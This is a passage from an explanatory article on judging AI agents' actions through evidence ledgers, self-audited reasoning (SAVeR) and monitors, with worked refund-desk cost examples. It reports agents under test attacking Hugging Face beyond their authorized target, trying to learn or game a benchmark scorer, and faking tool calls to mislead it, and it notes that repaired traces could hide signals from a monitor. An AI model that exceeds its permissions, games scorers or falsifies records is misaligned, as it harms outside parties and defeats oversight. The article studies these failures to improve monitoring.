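Lin and colleagues also withheld one decisive record in 43 single-action cases. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its developer's framework. Withholding the record reduced the probability of acting by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the affected tool at some point. They may have called it after acting or to request a different record, so this doesn't prove that they saw the record was missing and acted anyway.

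The researchers then tried to make the agents more careful.

| Condition, with the record still missing | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Relevant tool responses collected and presented to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester claims to have checked the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |

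The explicit warning had no clear effect. Surprisingly, the agents acted least often when the requester vouched for the missing record, perhaps because the claim seemed suspicious or drew attention to the record's absence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include an analysis of the agents' reasoning.

The method's main limit is that it captures, in Lin and colleagues' words, "observable support rather than internal reliance". The refund agent might look up every required fact and then issue the refund because of the threat. The ledger would approve that refund, which is reasonable because the customer is owed the money. If the next customer makes the same threat without a duplicate charge, the ledger should stop the refund, whatever the agent's motive. The method is therefore better suited to judging one action than to predicting how the agent will behave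 elsewhere.

It also depends on someone listing the required facts correctly. In one case, Claude completed three of four steps in a compliance filing, but the software blocked the last one because Claude hadn't consulted a particular legal rule. Blocking it was sensible only if the rule was really necessary. Human reviewers disagreed with 3 of 150 approvals by the software and 2 of 150 rejections, though the reviewers belonged to the research team. A shop can list the facts required for a refund, but writing such a list would be much harder for a coding agent that might run any command.

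The ledger can also be part of the agent's procedure. In a supplementary study, Lin and colleagues had agents choose questions, look up the answers and cite the relevant tool calls before acting. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, success on single actions rose from 52.7% to 74.0%, but on the most complex workflows it fell from 64.4% to 32.6%. The software checked only that the cited calls existed, so the agent still had to judge whether they supported the action.

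### Repairing the reasoning before the action

Yuan and colleagues go a step further with Self-Audited Verified Reasoning (SAVeR), which they published at the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics. The agent audits its reasoning and corrects it before committing to an answer or action. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reasons about the task in four styles, or personas, such as one that starts from assumptions and one that starts from evidence. Each produces a candidate belief, consisting of a conclusion and the reasoning for it.
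2. SAVeR selects two candidates, favouring ones that are good and structurally different.
3. An auditor looks for six kinds of fault, such as a missing assumption, circular reasoning or an unjustified inference, and records the step where each occurs.
4. The model changes only the faulty steps, and the auditor checks them again, for up to ten rounds.
5. The agent commits to the better candidate, with a penalty for any faults that remain.

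The second step selects candidates at random, but it is unlikely to select similar ones together. For two candidates of equal quality, the chance of selection is proportional to 1 − *k*², where *k* is their similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.2 is about five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with a similarity of 0.9 (0.96 against 0.19). The auditor is therefore less likely to examine two versions of the same mistake.

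For example, a model had to find an arena's seating capacity and guessed 3,700 from a range of plausible values. The auditor flagged the guess, and the repaired reasoning used the exact number from a retrieved source.

Yuan and colleagues tested SAVeR on six question-answering and fact-checking benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

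| Method | Exactly correct answers | Faults per trace | Traces with no detected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 1.98 | 24.9% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 1.33 | 36.7% |
| SAVeR without auditing | 43.8% | 1.37 | 42.7% |
| SAVeR without repair | 44.0% | 1.56 | 33.7% |
| SAVeR | 43.7% | 0.37 | 81.4% |

SAVeR greatly reduced the number of detected faults, but Yuan and colleagues counted them with the same auditing protocol that guides the repairs. A method that rewrites text until an auditor finds no faults should score well with that auditor, even if another would still find some. The paper's main comparison needed an independent judge or human labels.

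If the refund agent leaves the threat out of its trace, SAVeR has nothing to repair, so even with a perfect auditor the measure would show support rather than faithfulness. Accuracy was about the same without the repairs, which gives little reason to think they changed how the model reached its answers.

Better-supported reasoning is valuable if the agent actually acts on it. But repairing the reasoning could make monitoring harder by removing an unjustified step that would have alerted the monitor. A team that uses SAVeR should keep the original traces and audit reports, and its monitor should read them along with the repaired version.

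### Inferring motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning.

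METR concluded that the agents "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, although their actions alone might suggest that they wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. Many of them had impossible tasks and had found a way to generate the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so an outsider who knew only how the scorer really worked would have missed this motive.

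METR had AI agents label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In a further classification, about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR often found these two motives hard to separate, because an agent might want earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

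The conclusion about the group is more secure than the label for any one agent because it fits the agents' messages to one another and their earlier projects, which were also aimed at the scorer. METR didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail. The agents that did the labeling ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR found these labeling agents unreliable and prone to adopting the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and couldn't rule out that they had lied. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't edit its reasoning to test whether the stated motives affected its actions.

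The traces gave more direct evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts for this and found that agents often acknowledged such behaviour was unintended. It found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board at the time joined in. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out, so agents could make the same kind of statement before joining in or staying out. METR didn't measure how often each happened, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

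The incident also casts doubt on the idea that tool records are more reliable than reasoning. Agents faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as METR could tell, only in small tests. They wanted to mislead the scorer but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, and one doubted that anyone logged it. An evidence ledger is therefore only as reliable as the source of its entries, so the refund desk's database should record each lookup itself, somewhere the agent can't write.

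### Debugging, review and approval

How much a trace should count depends on what happens if it is misleading.

| Use | Cost of a misleading trace | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A developer follows a false lead. | The original trace and a way to rerun the agent |
| Sending an action to human review | A person checks a good action, or a bad one gets through. | The warning's rates before bad and good actions, the share of bad actions, and the cost of a review |
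| Approving an action without review | A bad action takes effect. | Proof that few bad actions have clean traces, and a separate check of permission and support |

Debugging requires the least from a reasoning trace, because a developer can test the explanation it gives. If the agent wrote that only one kettle had shipped, the developer can correct the record and run the agent again to see whether its action changes. Even an incomplete or partly false trace may help the developer find the fault. Similarly, the motives that METR inferred give developers reason to remove impossible tasks and tell agents how the scorer works, though they need not rely on the traces alone to justify either change.

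Suppose a review costs the shop $3 and always catches a bad action. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of a bad action times the loss it would cause is more than $3. At the original probability of 1%, that means reviewing every action that could lose more than $300. The table shows when the two invented monitors would change that decision.

| Monitor | Potential loss for which a warning adds a review | Potential loss for which a clean trace saves one |
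|---|---|---|
| Warns before 60% of bad actions | $28 to $300 | $300 to $708 |
| Warns before 10% of bad actions | $152 to $300 | $300 to $317 |

Even the weaker monitor's warnings are worth following for many mid-sized refunds, but its clean traces almost never justify skipping a review. A $49.99 refund with a clean trace can go through without review mainly because little is at stake, since the shop wouldn't review it at the original 1% either. The reviewer should look at the order record before the trace, because a plausible explanation could persuade a reviewer as easily as it could persuade a supervisor.

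Approving actions without review requires much more evidence when the stakes are high. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions with clean traces are bad, the shop would have to check about 3,000 of them at random and find no bad ones. It would need to repeat this after changing the model or the framework, and keep checking a random sample afterwards. Otherwise it would never look at the bad actions that leave clean traces, and it would overestimate the monitor's accuracy.

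It is safer to require approval from checks that don't depend on the agent's explanation of its actions. The framework would confirm that the rules allow the refund and that the ledger contains every required fact about C2. It could still block a refund that passed those checks because of something in the trace, for instance if the agent wrote that it was paying to avoid a bad review, but it would never approve a refund that failed them because the explanation was good.
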